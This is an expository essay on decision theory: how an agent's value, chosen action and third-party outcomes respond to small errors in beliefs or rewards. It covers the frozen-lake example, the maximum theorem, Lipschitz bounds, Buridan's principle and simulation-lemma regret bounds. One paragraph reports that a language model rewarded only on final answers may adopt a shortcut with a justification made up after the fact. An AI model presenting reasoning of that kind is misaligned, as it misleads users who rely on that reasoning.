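# Continuity of an agent's choices under small errors in its world model

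## Beliefs, choices and what continuity means

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (a person, a firm, a machine) should choose between actions with uncertain results. The standard rule is to maximize expected utility. The agent gives every possible result a utility, which is a number for how good that result is. For each action, it multiplies the utility of each result by the result's probability and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the highest sum. The probabilities are usually estimates, so it matters how small changes in them affect the agent's behaviour. This is a question of continuity, which means that small enough changes in the input produce only small changes in the output.

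Statisticians have long worried about how small errors in probabilities affect conclusions. Kadane and Chuang (1976), in *Stable Decision Problems*, start from the probabilist Bruno de Finetti's remark that any opinion is "only vaguely acceptable", so one should know how an answer changes when the opinion behind it shifts within a reasonable neighbourhood. Stanca (2023), in *Robust Bayesian Choice*, describes the hope behind such work as an informal continuity principle that a small enough error in the probabilities should change the conclusions only slightly. The principle fails in some ordinary problems, and whether it fails in a given problem depends on what counts as a small error and which conclusion one examines.

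### The frozen lake

A robot has to get to the far side of a frozen lake. It can cross on the ice or take a detour along the shore. Crossing is worth +10 to the robot if the ice holds and -90 if the ice breaks. The detour is worth 0 either way. Write p for the robot's probability that the ice holds. The expected utility of crossing is then

10p - 90(1 - p) = 100p - 90,

which is positive when p is above 0.9 and negative when p is below it. At p = 0.91 crossing is worth 1, and the robot walks onto the ice. At p = 0.89 crossing is worth -1, and the robot goes round.

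There is also a fishing net on the route, worth 30 to its owner. Crossing destroys the net whether or not the ice holds, but the robot's utility leaves out this loss. Improving the robot's estimate of p would not make it count the net, because p concerns only the ice.

In the vocabulary of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, crossing and detouring are acts, "the ice holds" and "the ice breaks" are states, and each combination of an act and a state leads to an outcome. The expected utility of an act A is the sum, over all outcomes o, of P_A(o) × U(o), where P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A and U(o) is the utility of o. The scale of U is arbitrary, since doubling every utility or adding 7 to each doesn't change the ranking of the acts. A difference of 1 between two acts is therefore large or small only relative to other differences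 in the problem, such as the 100 between ice that holds and ice that breaks. According to the same entry, if utilities measure one person's preferences, there is no clear way to compare Alice's 10 with Bob's 10. The lake example assumes that all the numbers are on a common scale, so that we can compare the owner's 30 with the robot's 10.

### World models and policies

An agent's world model, or its "beliefs", is the set of probabilities it assigns to states of the world and to the results of its actions. The robot's p is a very small example. Machine learning researchers use "world model" more loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds it applied to video generators, learned simulators and models of physical dynamics, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reports no consensus on what a world model fundamentally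 is. Still, the probabilistic core is fairly standard. *OpenWorldLib* (2026) lists three parts: the probability of the next state given the present state and action, of an observation given the state, and of a reward given the state and action.

These probabilities need not be stored in a separate, identifiable component. *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) argues that any sufficiently general and capable goal-directed agent must have learned a world model, whether or not anybody built one in. Small shifts in belief are routine, because an agent updates its beliefs as it acts and receives partial observations. For example, a robot that taps the ice with a pole may raise a probability from 0.89 to 0.91 after hearing one dull sound.

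A policy is a rule that gives, for each situation, an action or a probability distribution over actions. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. A randomized policy may spread it over several, for instance by crossing three times in ten. Argmax choice is the policy of always taking an action with the highest expected utility. Actions can tie for the highest. At p = 0.9, for example, crossing and detouring both have an expected utility of 0. In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) counts a policy as optimal if it puts all its probability on the best actions, so at a tie a coin toss is as good as either option.

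The margin is the difference in expected utility between the best action and the second best. At p = 0.91 it is 1. If the robot's estimate of p could easily be off by 0.05, its expected utility for crossing could be off by 5. The robot then faces a near-tie, meaning that the margin is smaller than the likely error. One can also measure closeness by how much the initial probabilities must change before a different option becomes best, which Fishburn, Murphy and Isaacs (1968) examined in *Sensitivity of Decisions to Probability Estimation Errors*. For the robot, that change is 0.01 at p = 0.91 and 0.09 at p = 0.99.

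### Continuity and the Lipschitz constant

A map is continuous at a point if one can hold its output as close as one likes to the output at that point by keeping the input close enough. This puts no limit on how fast the output moves. The Lipschitz constant does. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, define it for a map f as the largest value (strictly, the least upper bound) of

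d₂(f(x), f(y)) / d₁(x, y)

over all pairs of different inputs x and y, where d₁ measures distance between inputs and d₂ distance between outputs. The map is Lipschitz if the constant is finite.

The expected utility of the robot's best option is 0 up to p = 0.9 and 100p - 90 above it. It never changes by more than 100 times the change in p, so its Lipschitz constant is 100. The square root of p is continuous but not Lipschitz, because its slope grows without limit near zero. A function with a jump is neither continuous nor Lipschitz. Even a finite Lipschitz constant may be of little practical use. With a constant of 10,000, the robot's probability of crossing could still go from 0 to 1 while p changes by 0.0001.

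Asadi and colleagues write both distances as subscripts on the symbol for the Lipschitz constant. A claim that a rule of choice is Lipschitz has no meaning until someone specifies the two distances.

### How far apart are two beliefs?

Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event. It runs from 0 to 1, and the beliefs p = 0.89 and p = 0.91 are 0.02 apart. Some authors double it, which changes every constant that depends on it. The distance between two beliefs does not depend on how near the states are. If one robot is certain that the ice is 10 centimetres thick and another is certain that it is 10.1, their beliefs are at distance 1, the same as if the second robot were certain of open water.

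Wasserstein distance does account for how close states are to each other. If each belief is a heap of earth spread over the possible states, the Wasserstein distance between two beliefs is the least average distance the earth must be carried to turn one heap into the other. By this measure, the beliefs of the two robots above are 0.1 centimetres apart.

A sequence of beliefs converges weakly to a limit if the expected value of every bounded, continuous function approaches its expected value under the limit. For example, certainty that the ice is 10 + 1/n centimetres thick converges weakly, as n grows, to certainty that it is 10 centimetres thick.

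The choice between total variation and Wasserstein distance hardly matters in the two-state lake. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, collect inequalities showing that the two distances bound each other up to a constant factor when there are finitely many states. With infinitely many states, either distance can shrink to zero while the other does not. The robots' beliefs about thickness can be arbitrarily close in Wasserstein distance while their total variation distance stays at 1. Gibbs and Su give an example of the opposite case, from Richard Dudley, in which a belief puts probability 1/n on the number n and the rest on 0. As n grows, its total variation distance from certainty of 0 shrinks to zero, but its Wasserstein distance stays at 1 because probability 1/n must move a distance of n.

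The choice of distance between beliefs can also determine whether a decision rule is continuous. An agent that guesses an unknown number and loses the square of its error does best to guess the mean of its belief. Stanca moves a fraction 1/n of the belief to the value n². This changes the belief by at most 1/n in total variation but moves the best guess by about n. At n = 100, a 1% change in belief moves the guess by about 100. Kadane and Chuang's original version puts the stray probability at n, so the guess moves by about 1 however small the change in belief. The rule is therefore discontinuous in total variation, but it is Lipschitz with constant 1 in Wasserstein distance, because the means of two beliefs never differ by more than the Wasserstein distance between them.

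A world model learned from data may never get close to the truth in total variation, although that distance has a plain meaning and gives strong results. A finite sample yields a belief that puts all its probability on finitely many points. If the true distribution is continuous, the total variation distance between the two stays at 1 however large the sample is. *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* (Zhou, Song and Yüksel, 2024) therefore uses Wasserstein distance, in which learned models do converge to the truth under mild conditions.

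Weaker notions of closeness support weaker guarantees, though. In *Robustness to incorrect priors in partially observed stochastic control* (2018), Kara and Yüksel show that the lowest expected cost an agent can achieve is continuous in its initial belief under total variation, given mild conditions, but not in general under weak convergence. Their counterexample is a sensor that reports a quantity correctly half the time and otherwise reports 0. If the quantity is 0 or 1 with equal probability, a reading of 0 is ambiguous, and the best possible guesses have an expected squared error of 1/6. If the value 0 is replaced by 1/n, a reading of 0 can only mean that the sensor failed, and the expected error approaches 1/8 as n grows. (The paper prints 3/16 for this limit, apparently an arithmetic slip, but either value differs from 1/6.) In a companion paper, *Robustness to incorrect system models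 in stochastic control* (2018), they show that continuity under errors in the transition probabilities also needs further restrictions when total variation is replaced by weak convergence.

### How far apart are two choices?

The same problem arises with the agent's choices. Steering 10 degrees to the left is nearly the same as steering 10.1 degrees, and the natural distance between the two actions is 0.1 degrees. But if each action is represented as a policy, a probability distribution with all its weight on one angle, the total variation distance between them is 1, while the Wasserstein distance over angles is still 0.1 degrees. Xu remarks that the continuity of optimal policies "depends critically" on the choice of distance.

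The total variation distance between any two different actions is 1, so under that distance a deterministic policy can be continuous only where its action does not change with beliefs. A driver who turns the wheel smoothly as the road comes into view would count as jumping at every instant. When actions lie on a scale, it seems more sensible to measure the distance between them on that scale.

The robot at the lake, however, has no action halfway between crossing and going round, so the only policies in between are randomized ones. Crossing with probability 0.50 and crossing with probability 0.51 are 0.01 apart in total variation, so the robot's policy is continuous if its probability of crossing rises gradually with p, as it does under a softmax policy. On any given morning, the robot still either crosses the ice or doesn't, and the net is still either whole or destroyed.

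### Value, choice and result by another standard

Three things may or may not be continuous in an agent's beliefs: the value it expects, the action it takes, and the result by somebody else's standard. Everything that follows turns on keeping them apart. Around the robot's threshold they behave like this:

| Probability that the ice holds | Value the robot expects | Action | Loss to the net's owner |
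|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 0 | detour | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 | either | 0 or 30 |
| 0.91 | 1 | cross | 30 |

The expected value is continuous at 0.9, but the action switches there. The maximum theorem gives general conditions under which the value must be continuous. Stanca calls preferences "robust" when the value is continuous in beliefs and "strongly robust" when the optimal choice also converges.

Somebody else's standard can differ from the agent's in its probabilities or in its utilities. Control theorists mostly study differences in probabilities. Zhou and colleagues, like Kara and Yüksel, ask how much performance an agent loses when it applies a policy made for a wrong model to the true system. Suppose the true probability that the ice holds is 0.89 and the robot believes it is 0.91. The robot crosses, which under the true model yields 1 unit less expected utility than the detour. This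 loss is the robot's regret, and it shrinks as the error in p shrinks.

The owner loses 30 whether the robot's estimate rises from 0.89 to 0.91 or only from 0.89999 to 0.90001. If the robot's utility included the net, crossing would be worth 100p - 120, which is negative even when the ice is certain to hold, so the robot should never cross. Yet by its own utility, the robot gains or loses almost nothing by switching near p = 0.9. The jump is only part of the problem. A robot that is sure of the ice will cross and destroy the net however smooth its policy is, because its utility leaves the net out.

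Xu applies a similar analysis to language models, with changes in the reward instead of the changes in belief in the lake example. A model rewarded only for correct final answers gets the same reward for sound reasoning as for a shortcut with a justification made up afterwards. Because the rewards are equal, a very small change in the reward can determine which of the two the user gets, and they are very different for a user who relies on the reasoning.

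## Why the best option jumps

As the frozen-lake robot's probability p passes 0.9, the robot's expected value changes continuously but its action switches. A very wide class of decision problems behave this way, and the standard result about this behavior is the maximum theorem, which Claude Berge proved in 1959.

### The maximum theorem

Write f(a, b) for the expected utility of action a under belief b, and C(b) for the set of actions available under b. Define

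V(b) = the maximum of f(a, b) over all a in C(b),

A*(b) = the set of all a in C(b) for which f(a, b) = V(b).

V(b) is the value of acting optimally, and A*(b) is the set of best actions. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) states the theorem as follows. If the function f is continuous, and C(b) is nonempty, compact and continuous in b, then V is continuous, and A* is nonempty, compact and upper hemicontinuous. A set of numbers is compact if it is bounded and includes its end points, and every finite set is compact.

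Upper hemicontinuity means that any open set containing all of A*(b) also contains A*(b′) for every belief b′ close enough to b. So a small change in belief can't introduce a best action far from every action that was best at b. Lower hemicontinuity requires that every action in A*(b) still has a best action close to it after a small change, which the theorem does not guarantee. At p = 0.9 the robot's best actions are crossing and detouring, but at 0.9001 only crossing is best, and at 0.8999 only detouring is. Xu describes this as the set of optimal actions abruptly shrinking.

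The proof is short when the available actions are always the same finite set. If a change in belief changes every expected utility by at most e, it changes the highest one by at most e, so V is continuous. For the set of best actions, suppose that beliefs b₁, b₂, ... converge to b and that the same action a is best at all of them. Then f(a, bₙ) ≥ f(a′, bₙ) for every rival a′, and in the limit f(a, b) ≥ f(a′, b), so a is also best at b. But an action can be best at b without being best at any of the beliefs bₙ. For example, crossing is a best action at p = 0.9 but not when p is just below 0.9.

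With finitely many states, expected utility is a weighted sum of fixed numbers, so f is always continuous in the probabilities. Continuity fails for the agent in the previous section that guesses an unknown number and loses the square of its error. Because its losses have no upper limit, a tiny probability of a huge number can change its expected loss by any amount under total variation distance. This makes its guess jump without the tie between options that causes the lake robot's jump.

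### Every deterministic rule jumps somewhere

With finitely many actions, any deterministic rule, whether argmax or another, has a jump unless it always picks the same action.

Let B be a connected set of beliefs, meaning that it can't be split into two nonempty open parts that don't overlap. The set of all probability distributions over a given list of states is connected, because a straight line of mixtures joins any two of them. Let g be a continuous map from B to a finite set of actions, and let a be an action that g assigns to some belief. Different actions are at least some fixed distance apart, so if g maps a belief to a, it also maps all nearby beliefs to a, because g is continuous. The beliefs that g maps to a therefore form an open set, and by the same reasoning so do the beliefs that g maps to any other action. These two sets don't overlap, and together they make up B. Since B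 is connected and the first set isn't empty, the second must be empty, so g maps every belief in B to a.

We can also locate the jump by repeatedly halving an interval of beliefs. Suppose a robot goes round at p = 0.89 and crosses at p = 0.91. At p = 0.90 it does one or the other, so one half of the interval still has different actions at its ends. Keeping that half and repeating the step, we have after twenty halvings two beliefs about 0.00000002 apart at which the robot acts differently.

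Neither argument relies on expected utility. If a cautious robot crosses only when p is above 0.99, its choice still jumps, but at 0.99 instead of 0.9. A rule can avoid a jump only if actions lie on a continuum, the rule randomizes, or beliefs come in separate clusters (for instance, if p can only be 0.2 or 0.99).

### How a tiny change in reward switches a policy

Xu proves a more specific result about agents that act repeatedly. In the model, a Markov decision process, the agent takes an action a in a state s, receives a reward R(s, a) and moves to a new state s′ with some probability. Each step of delay multiplies the worth of a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted total if the agent takes a in s and acts optimally from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

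Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)].

Xu keeps the transition probabilities fixed and varies the rewards. If no reward changes by more than e, no action value changes by more than e/(1 - γ), but the policy can still change abruptly.

Suppose actions a₁ and a₂ tie for best in state s₀, and the policy takes a₁. To show a discontinuity, Xu needs rewards that are arbitrarily close to the original ones but make a₁ no longer best. Changing a reward directly also changes the value of every state from which the agent can reach that reward, so the effect on the tie is hard to follow. Xu therefore chooses the new action values first and then derives the rewards from them.

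1. Add a bump to the action values. The bump is a continuous function φ(s, a) between 0 and 1. It equals 1 at (s₀, a₂) and 0 at the other actions that tie in s₀. The new action values are Q_ε = Q + εφ, where ε is a small positive number.

2. Solve the Bellman equation for the reward, which gives R_ε(s, a) = Q_ε(s, a) - γ × E[max over a′ of Q_ε(s′, a′)]. For any given rewards the Bellman equation has exactly one solution, so Q_ε really is the optimal action-value function for R_ε.

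3. Check that the new rewards are close to the old. The first term has moved by at most ε and the second by at most γε, so no reward has changed by more than (1 + γ)ε. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, that is 0.0019.

4. Compare the actions in s₀. Action a₂ now beats each action it used to tie with by ε. It also still beats every action that was already worse, because the bump raises no action by more than it raises a₂.

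For every positive ε, a₂ is the only best action, so the policy has to switch from a₁ to a₂ however small the change in reward.

The construction depends on being able to raise the value of one action alone, which a change in belief can't always do. If two routes across the lake are equally good in every state of the ice, no change in p will make one better than the other, and the robot can keep choosing the same route as p changes. But crossing and detouring tie only at p = 0.9, so any change in p from there breaks the tie.

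Choosing at random among the tied options doesn't remove the jump. Suppose m actions tie and the policy gives each a probability of 1/m. After the bump, a₂ has probability 1. Its probability has risen by 1 - 1/m, so the policy has moved by

(m - 1)/m

in total variation distance. This is 0.5 for two tied options and 0.9 for ten, so the jump grows with the number of ties. At the lake, tossing a coin at exactly p = 0.9 makes the probability of crossing go from 0 to 0.5 to 1, which is two jumps at the same point instead of one. Other ways of breaking the tie do no better, since an optimal policy must cross with probability 0 just below 0.9 and with probability 1 just above it. A policy can only be continuous there if it sometimes takes the worse action, as it does under the entropy regularization (a bonus for randomness) that Xu also analyses.

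### When the choice does not jump

Argmax choice is stable away from ties. If each action's estimated expected utility is off by at most e, the best action can look worse by up to e and a rival can look better by up to e, so the margin between them shrinks by at most 2e. Pokou (2026) uses this argument in *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* to prove that the chosen action stays the same wherever the true margin is more than 2e. The same bound holds with true and estimated utilities swapped, so an agent that knows e can check the condition on its own estimated margin.

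Applying this to beliefs requires converting an error in probability into an error in utility. If the possible utilities of an action span a range U, an error of d in total variation distance changes its expected utility by at most U × d. Crossing the lake has a range of 100, so an error of 0.02 in p changes its expected utility by at most 2. At p = 0.95 the margin is 5, more than twice that, and the robot is right to cross. At p = 0.93 the margin is only 3 and the condition fails, although crossing is still right because the true p can't be below 0.91. The factor of 2 covers the worst case, in which the estimates for both actions are wrong in opposite directions. Here only the estimate for crossing can be wrong, because the detour is worth 0 whether or not the ice holds.

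Errors build up over a sequence of decisions. By Xu's bound on action values, an error of at most e in each reward cannot change the best action if its value exceeds the next best by more than 2e/(1 - γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, that margin is 200e.

The margin condition can't hold everywhere if the agent ever switches actions. Pokou also shows that when action values vary continuously with the state, the margin is zero on every boundary between regions with different best actions. The margin therefore shrinks to zero as the state approaches a boundary, and any error, however small, is too large to meet the condition at states close enough to the boundary.

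An agent whose actions lie on a scale, such as speeds or steering angles, can adjust gradually instead, provided its expected utility has a sufficiently sharp peak. In one dimension, a function is strongly concave with modulus μ if its slope falls by at least μ for every unit moved to the right. If expected utility is strongly concave and the agent's estimate of its slope (in several dimensions, the gradient) is off by at most e, the agent's choice is off by at most e/μ. To see why, suppose both the agent's choice and the best action lie inside the permitted range. The estimated slope is zero at the agent's choice, so the true slope there is at most e in size. The true slope is zero at the best action and changes by at least μ per unit, so the two points are at most e/μ apart.

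*Optimization with First-Order Surrogate Functions* (2013) has a version in terms of Lipschitz constants. If a unit change in some parameter changes the gradient by at most L, the best action is Lipschitz in that parameter with constant L/μ. For the agent that guesses an unknown number, the slope of expected utility is -2 times the difference between the guess and the mean, so L and μ are both 2, and the guess moves exactly as much as the mean.

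Without the peak, the best action can jump even when the range of actions is continuous. Consider an investor who can hold any position a between -1 and 1 in an asset with expected return c, and whose utility is c × a. The slope is the same everywhere, so μ is zero. The best position is 1 when c is positive and -1 when c is negative, so it jumps from one end of the range to the other as c passes zero. A driver heading for a tree has a similar problem, because passing on either side is fine but steering midway between the two hits the tree.

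In control problems, the immediate reward may be concave in the action while the full objective, which includes future value, is not. *Physics-Informed Policy Iteration for High-Dimensional Hamilton--Jacobi--Bellman Equations* (2025) considers an agent that chooses the action maximizing the sum of the immediate reward and the action's effect on future value. The choice is Lipschitz in the gradient of the value function as long as the concavity of the reward exceeds the curvature that the dynamics can add. That curvature is larger when future value depends more steeply on the state. As the curvature approaches the concavity of the reward, the bound on the Lipschitz constant grows without limit.

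### How agents come to meet ties

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves that the reward functions under which two distinct options tie form a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it, like a line on a sheet of paper. A reward function drawn from any continuous distribution therefore has probability zero of producing an exact tie.

In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) fix a reward that depends on the state and let all the transition probabilities vary. They prove that the set of world models with more than one optimal policy has zero volume. With n states and m actions, the remaining world models fall into mⁿ regions of equal volume, one for each deterministic policy. For ten states and four actions, that makes 1,048,576 regions.

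The boundaries between these regions take up no volume, but an agent whose beliefs move continuously from one region to another has to cross one. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (Zhang, Imani and Lan, 2026) studies agents in an environment whose rewards and dynamics drift along a smooth path. The optimal policy is locally constant along stretches of the path where the margin stays above a fixed level in every state. At points the paper calls kinks, the margin reaches zero in at least one state, and the best action in that state can change. If the environment oscillates around a kink, the policy may "chatter", switching back and forth even though the environment hardly changes.

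For an agent with imperfect estimates, near-ties matter more than exact ties, and they are common when there are many options. Suppose the expected utilities of k options are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The probability that the best two are within 0.02 of each other is 1 - 0.98ᵏ, which is about 4% for two options and 87% for a hundred. Real options are seldom independent, but those that are variations on each other, such as two wordings of the same answer, are likely to be even closer.

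Acting more often also makes the margins between actions smaller. An action that lasts a hundredth of a second has little effect before the agent can choose again. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues, 2024) describes how the differences between action values shrink in proportion to the time between decisions, so noise can easily change the ranking of actions. The usual remedy, from Leemon Baird, is to learn the difference divided by the time step. The agent has to learn this quantity directly, because learning the ordinary action values and dividing afterwards would magnify the errors as much as the margins.

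### Buridan's principle

So far, a policy has been a mathematical function, which can jump, but a physical machine seems unable to. If the laws of physics are continuous, two machines that start in nearly the same condition should be in nearly the same condition at any given later time. Lamport (1984) uses this continuity to argue in *Buridan's Principle* that no physical device can make a discrete decision from a continuous range of inputs within a bounded time.

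The name comes from the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan and the story of an ass that starves halfway between two bales of hay. Suppose the bales are at positions 0 and 1, and Aₜ(x) is the position at time t of an ass that starts at x. An ass that starts at a bale stays there, so Aₜ(0) = 0 and Aₜ(1) = 1. If Aₜ(x) is continuous in x, it takes every value between 0 and 1. So for every t, some range of starting points leaves the ass between the bales at time t, even when t is longer than the ass can live without food.

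Lamport's modern example is a driver who stops at an unguarded railway crossing and must either cross before the train arrives or wait for it to pass. A driver who arrives early enough is on the far side when the train comes, and one who arrives late is on the near side. By continuity, some arrival times in between put the car on the track when the train comes. In practice, such a driver would start, hesitate and perhaps switch between the accelerator and the brake several times.

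Adopting a default, such as stopping whenever the decision is too close to call, would not remove the driver's difficulty. Lamport answers this objection, the most common one, by saying that a default "merely pushes the decision back one level". The driver must now decide whether the case is too close to call, and some cases will be borderline. The same is true of any default rule, because the argument assumes only continuity and nothing about how the driver decides. If the lake robot took the detour whenever crossing was worth less than 2, its threshold would move from p = 0.9 to p = 0.92, and the same difficulty would arise there. A driver who waits at every crossing whatever the time avoids the difficulty only because he makes no decision, and Lamport points out that nobody will wait for a train that is an hour away.

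Another objection is that random vibration would soon knock any device off balance, just as it would knock a ball off a knife edge. Lamport accepts that vibration prevents anyone from starving the ass on purpose. The ass could still starve by accident, because vibration is as likely to keep a randomly placed ball on the edge as to push it off.

A more technical objection is that some circuits always settle into one of two states, so the map from starting point to final state does jump. Lamport and Palais (2017), in *On the Glitch Phenomenon*, which they first circulated in 1976, explain why this is consistent with continuity. The device's behavior over any finite time depends continuously on its input, but inputs closer to the threshold take longer to settle, without limit. If a small imbalance doubles every microsecond, an imbalance of one millionth takes about 20 microseconds to reach full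 size, and an imbalance of one trillionth takes about 40. The final choice still jumps at zero imbalance, but no deadline is long enough for every input to settle.

Computer designers met this problem in circuits that have to decide whether a signal from another device has arrived. If 0 volts stands for 0 and 5 volts for 1, an undecided circuit may put out 2.5 volts, and one part of the machine may then read it as 0 while another reads it as 1. Lamport thinks that some early systems probably failed once or twice a week for this reason. The standard solution is to give the circuit more time to decide, because the probability that a well-designed circuit is still undecided falls exponentially with time.

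A program that compares two stored numbers doesn't have this problem, because stored bits have voltages in two separate ranges, so the possible inputs are not connected. The problem arises when the machine takes in a continuous quantity from outside, for instance through a camera. Lamport also concedes that no experiment could show that a decision takes unbounded time. He concludes that in practice a decision may occasionally take much longer than expected. How dangerous that is depends on whether the agent can safely wait. The driver heading for the tree can brake in time and then take as long as necessary to choose a side, and the lake robot can stay on the shore until it has chosen.

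## What a wrong switch costs

An argmax agent with a finite list of options has to switch somewhere, unless it always does the same thing. A simple deflationary argument suggests that this hardly matters:

1. A small error in the world model causes only a small error in the expected utility of each option.
2. Small errors in expected utility lead the agent to a wrong option only at a near-tie.
3. Near-tied options are almost equally good.
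4. Therefore a wrong switch costs almost nothing.

The claims about near-ties are correct as long as "good" means good by the agent's own utility function. The step from beliefs to expected utilities is weaker, and another flaw is that the argument leaves out whose utility function should count.

### The bound on regret

Let U(a) be the true expected utility of action a and Û(a) the agent's estimate, and suppose that no estimate is off by more than e. Let a* be the best action and â the one that the agent takes. The agent's regret is

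U(a*) - U(â) = [U(a*) - Û(a*)] + [Û(a*) - Û(â)] + [Û(â) - U(â)].

The outer brackets are estimation errors, so each is at most e. The middle one is at most zero, because the agent took the action with the highest estimate. The regret is therefore at most 2e, for any number of options. By the margin condition from the previous section, the agent can make a mistake only where the true margin is 2e or less, and its regret there is still at most 2e.

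At the lake, a robot that believes p is 0.91 when it is actually 0.89 has a regret of 1. Its estimate for crossing is off by 2, so the bound allows a regret of up to 4. But only that estimate can be wrong, so the regret can't exceed 2.

The robot's average regret is lower still, since most errors don't change what it does. Suppose the true p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.85 and 0.95, and the robot's estimate is always 0.02 too high. The robot wrongly crosses only when p is between 0.88 and 0.90, which happens one time in five, and it then loses 1 on average. Its average regret is 0.2. If the error were 0.01, the robot would wrongly cross half as often and lose half as much on average when it did, so its average regret would be 0.05.

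### Long tasks

An agent that acts many times can lose more, because a single mistake about where an action leads can affect everything that follows. The standard result is the simulation lemma, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to Kearns and Singh (2002). It compares how well one policy does in the true environment and in the agent's model. Suppose that all rewards are between 0 and 1, that the model's rewards are off by at most r, and that its probabilities for the next state are off by at most d in total variation distance. With a discount factor γ, the policy's value in the model differs from its true value by at most

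r/(1 - γ) + γd/(1 - γ)².

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use the three-bracket argument above to extend this result to the choice between policies. In the true environment, the policy that is best in the model does worse than the best policy by at most twice this amount.

The agent's effective horizon, 1/(1 - γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter to it. The value lost to a reward error grows in proportion to the horizon, but the loss from an error in the transition probabilities grows with the square of the horizon, because the model can be wrong about the next state at every step, and one such error can reduce the reward at every remaining step.

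Lobel and Parr show that the formula is too pessimistic when d is large. It keeps adding new errors at every step, until more than all of the probability has gone astray. They instead track the overlap between the true and the modelled distributions over states, which is still at least (1 - d)ᵗ after t steps. The difference in value is then at most

1/(1 - γ) - (1 - r)/(1 - γ(1 - d)),

and no smaller bound holds in general. To prove this, they construct an environment in which one state pays 1 at every step forever, and a model of it in which the agent has a probability d at each step of falling into a state that pays nothing.

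With γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 100. If the rewards are right and d is 0.001, the original formula gives 9.9 and the improved one 9.0. The agent could lose up to twice the improved figure, or 18, by planning with the model. At d = 0.01, the improved formula gives 49.7, so the possible loss is nearly the full 100. To guarantee a loss below 1, d would have to be below about 0.00005.

The actual loss may be much smaller than these upper bounds. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024) gives a finer version of the lemma, which adds up the errors in the predicted value of the next state, averaged over the states that the policy visits. Errors about states the agent never visits, or that confuse two equally good states, add nothing to this sum.

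However, a switch can take the agent to places that its model describes badly. For models learned from data, *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a version of the lemma in which the error also depends on how far the agent's policy diverges from the policy that collected the data. A robot that has only walked along the shore may have a poor model of the ice when it first decides to cross.

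### When a small error in belief is a large error in utility

The simulation lemma assumes that rewards have a limited range. It doesn't cover the agent that guesses an unknown number and loses the square of its error, because that loss has no limit. The agent's regret is the squared distance between its guess and the true mean. If it overlooks a probability of 1/n that the number is n², its guess is off by about n, so its regret is about n². At n = 100, an error of 0.01 in belief produces a regret of about 10,000. In Kadane and Chuang's version, where the overlooked number is n, the regret approaches 1 as the error in belief approaches zero. The 2e bound holds in both cases, but e doesn't shrink with the error in belief.

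Kadane and Chuang define stability for a pair consisting of a loss function and a belief H. Suppose the true belief and the agent's approximate belief both converge weakly to H, and the agent takes any decision whose expected loss under its approximate belief is within ε of the lowest possible. The pair is strongly stable if the agent's regret under the true belief always goes to zero as the beliefs converge and ε shrinks to zero. It is weakly stable if this holds only for a suitable choice among the near-best decisions.

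Their main positive result is that a loss function is strongly stable with every belief if it is bounded and varies continuously with the unknown state, uniformly over decisions. Under these conditions, the expected losses of all decisions converge uniformly as the beliefs converge, as the deflationary argument requires. Squared error meets the conditions if the unknown number and the guesses are confined to a bounded interval. Boundedness isn't always necessary, since absolute error is strongly stable without it.

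Continuity still matters when the losses are bounded. Suppose the ice holds if it is at least 10 centimetres thick, and the robot is certain that it is exactly 10. If the ice is really 9.999 centimetres thick, the robot crosses, falls through and gets -90 when it could have had 0, a regret of 90. Its belief was off by only a thousandth of a centimetre in Wasserstein distance. Kadane and Chuang find that a two-option problem of this kind can be unstable when the belief puts positive probability on exactly the critical value, but is strongly stable when it puts none there.

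Kadane and Srinivasan (1996), in *Bayesian Robustness and Stability*, report Salinetti's necessary and sufficient condition for the case where the agent decides by the limiting belief H and only the true belief varies. Roughly, some near-best decisions must stay within a bounded range as the belief converges. In the squared-error example, they grow without bound as n increases. Observations can prevent this. Kadane and Srinivasan require only that the loss multiplied by the likelihood of the observed data is bounded, so the loss itself can be unbounded if the data make very large numbers sufficiently unlikely. If the loss is also smooth and strictly convex, the best decision is differentiable in the prior belief, so a slight contamination of the belief changes the decision roughly in proportion to the contamination.

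Stability in Kadane and Chuang's sense concerns how much the agent loses, which can be little even if its choice jumps. Stanca distinguishes robust preferences, which require only the value to converge, from strongly robust ones, which require the choice to converge too. Stanca proves that preferences are robust if the set of options is compact and each option has bounded results that vary continuously with the state, and strongly robust if there is also only one best option. At p = 0.9 the lake robot has two best options, so its preferences are not strongly robust, but they are robust, which is all the deflationary argument requires.

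Recent work in control theory studies the same question for agents with imperfect sensors. Such an agent has two models that can be wrong, one of how the state changes and one of what its sensors report. Demirci, Kara and Yüksel (2025), in *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control*, show that if both models are close to the truth in total variation distance, the agent's beliefs evolve in nearly the right way, with no further assumptions. Closeness in Wasserstein distance is enough for the model of how the state changes if the distribution of sensor readings is Lipschitz in the state. They give counterexamples showing that it is not enough for the sensor model.

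The lake example illustrates why. The robot could have a sensor that prints 0 when the ice is sound and 0.001 when it is weak, or one that always prints 0. The two sensors' readings are never more than 0.001 apart in Wasserstein distance. At p = 0.5, a robot with the informative sensor crosses only on sound ice and gets 5 on average, while a robot with the useless sensor goes round and gets 0. A robot that mistakes the useless sensor for the informative one crosses every time and gets -40 on average.

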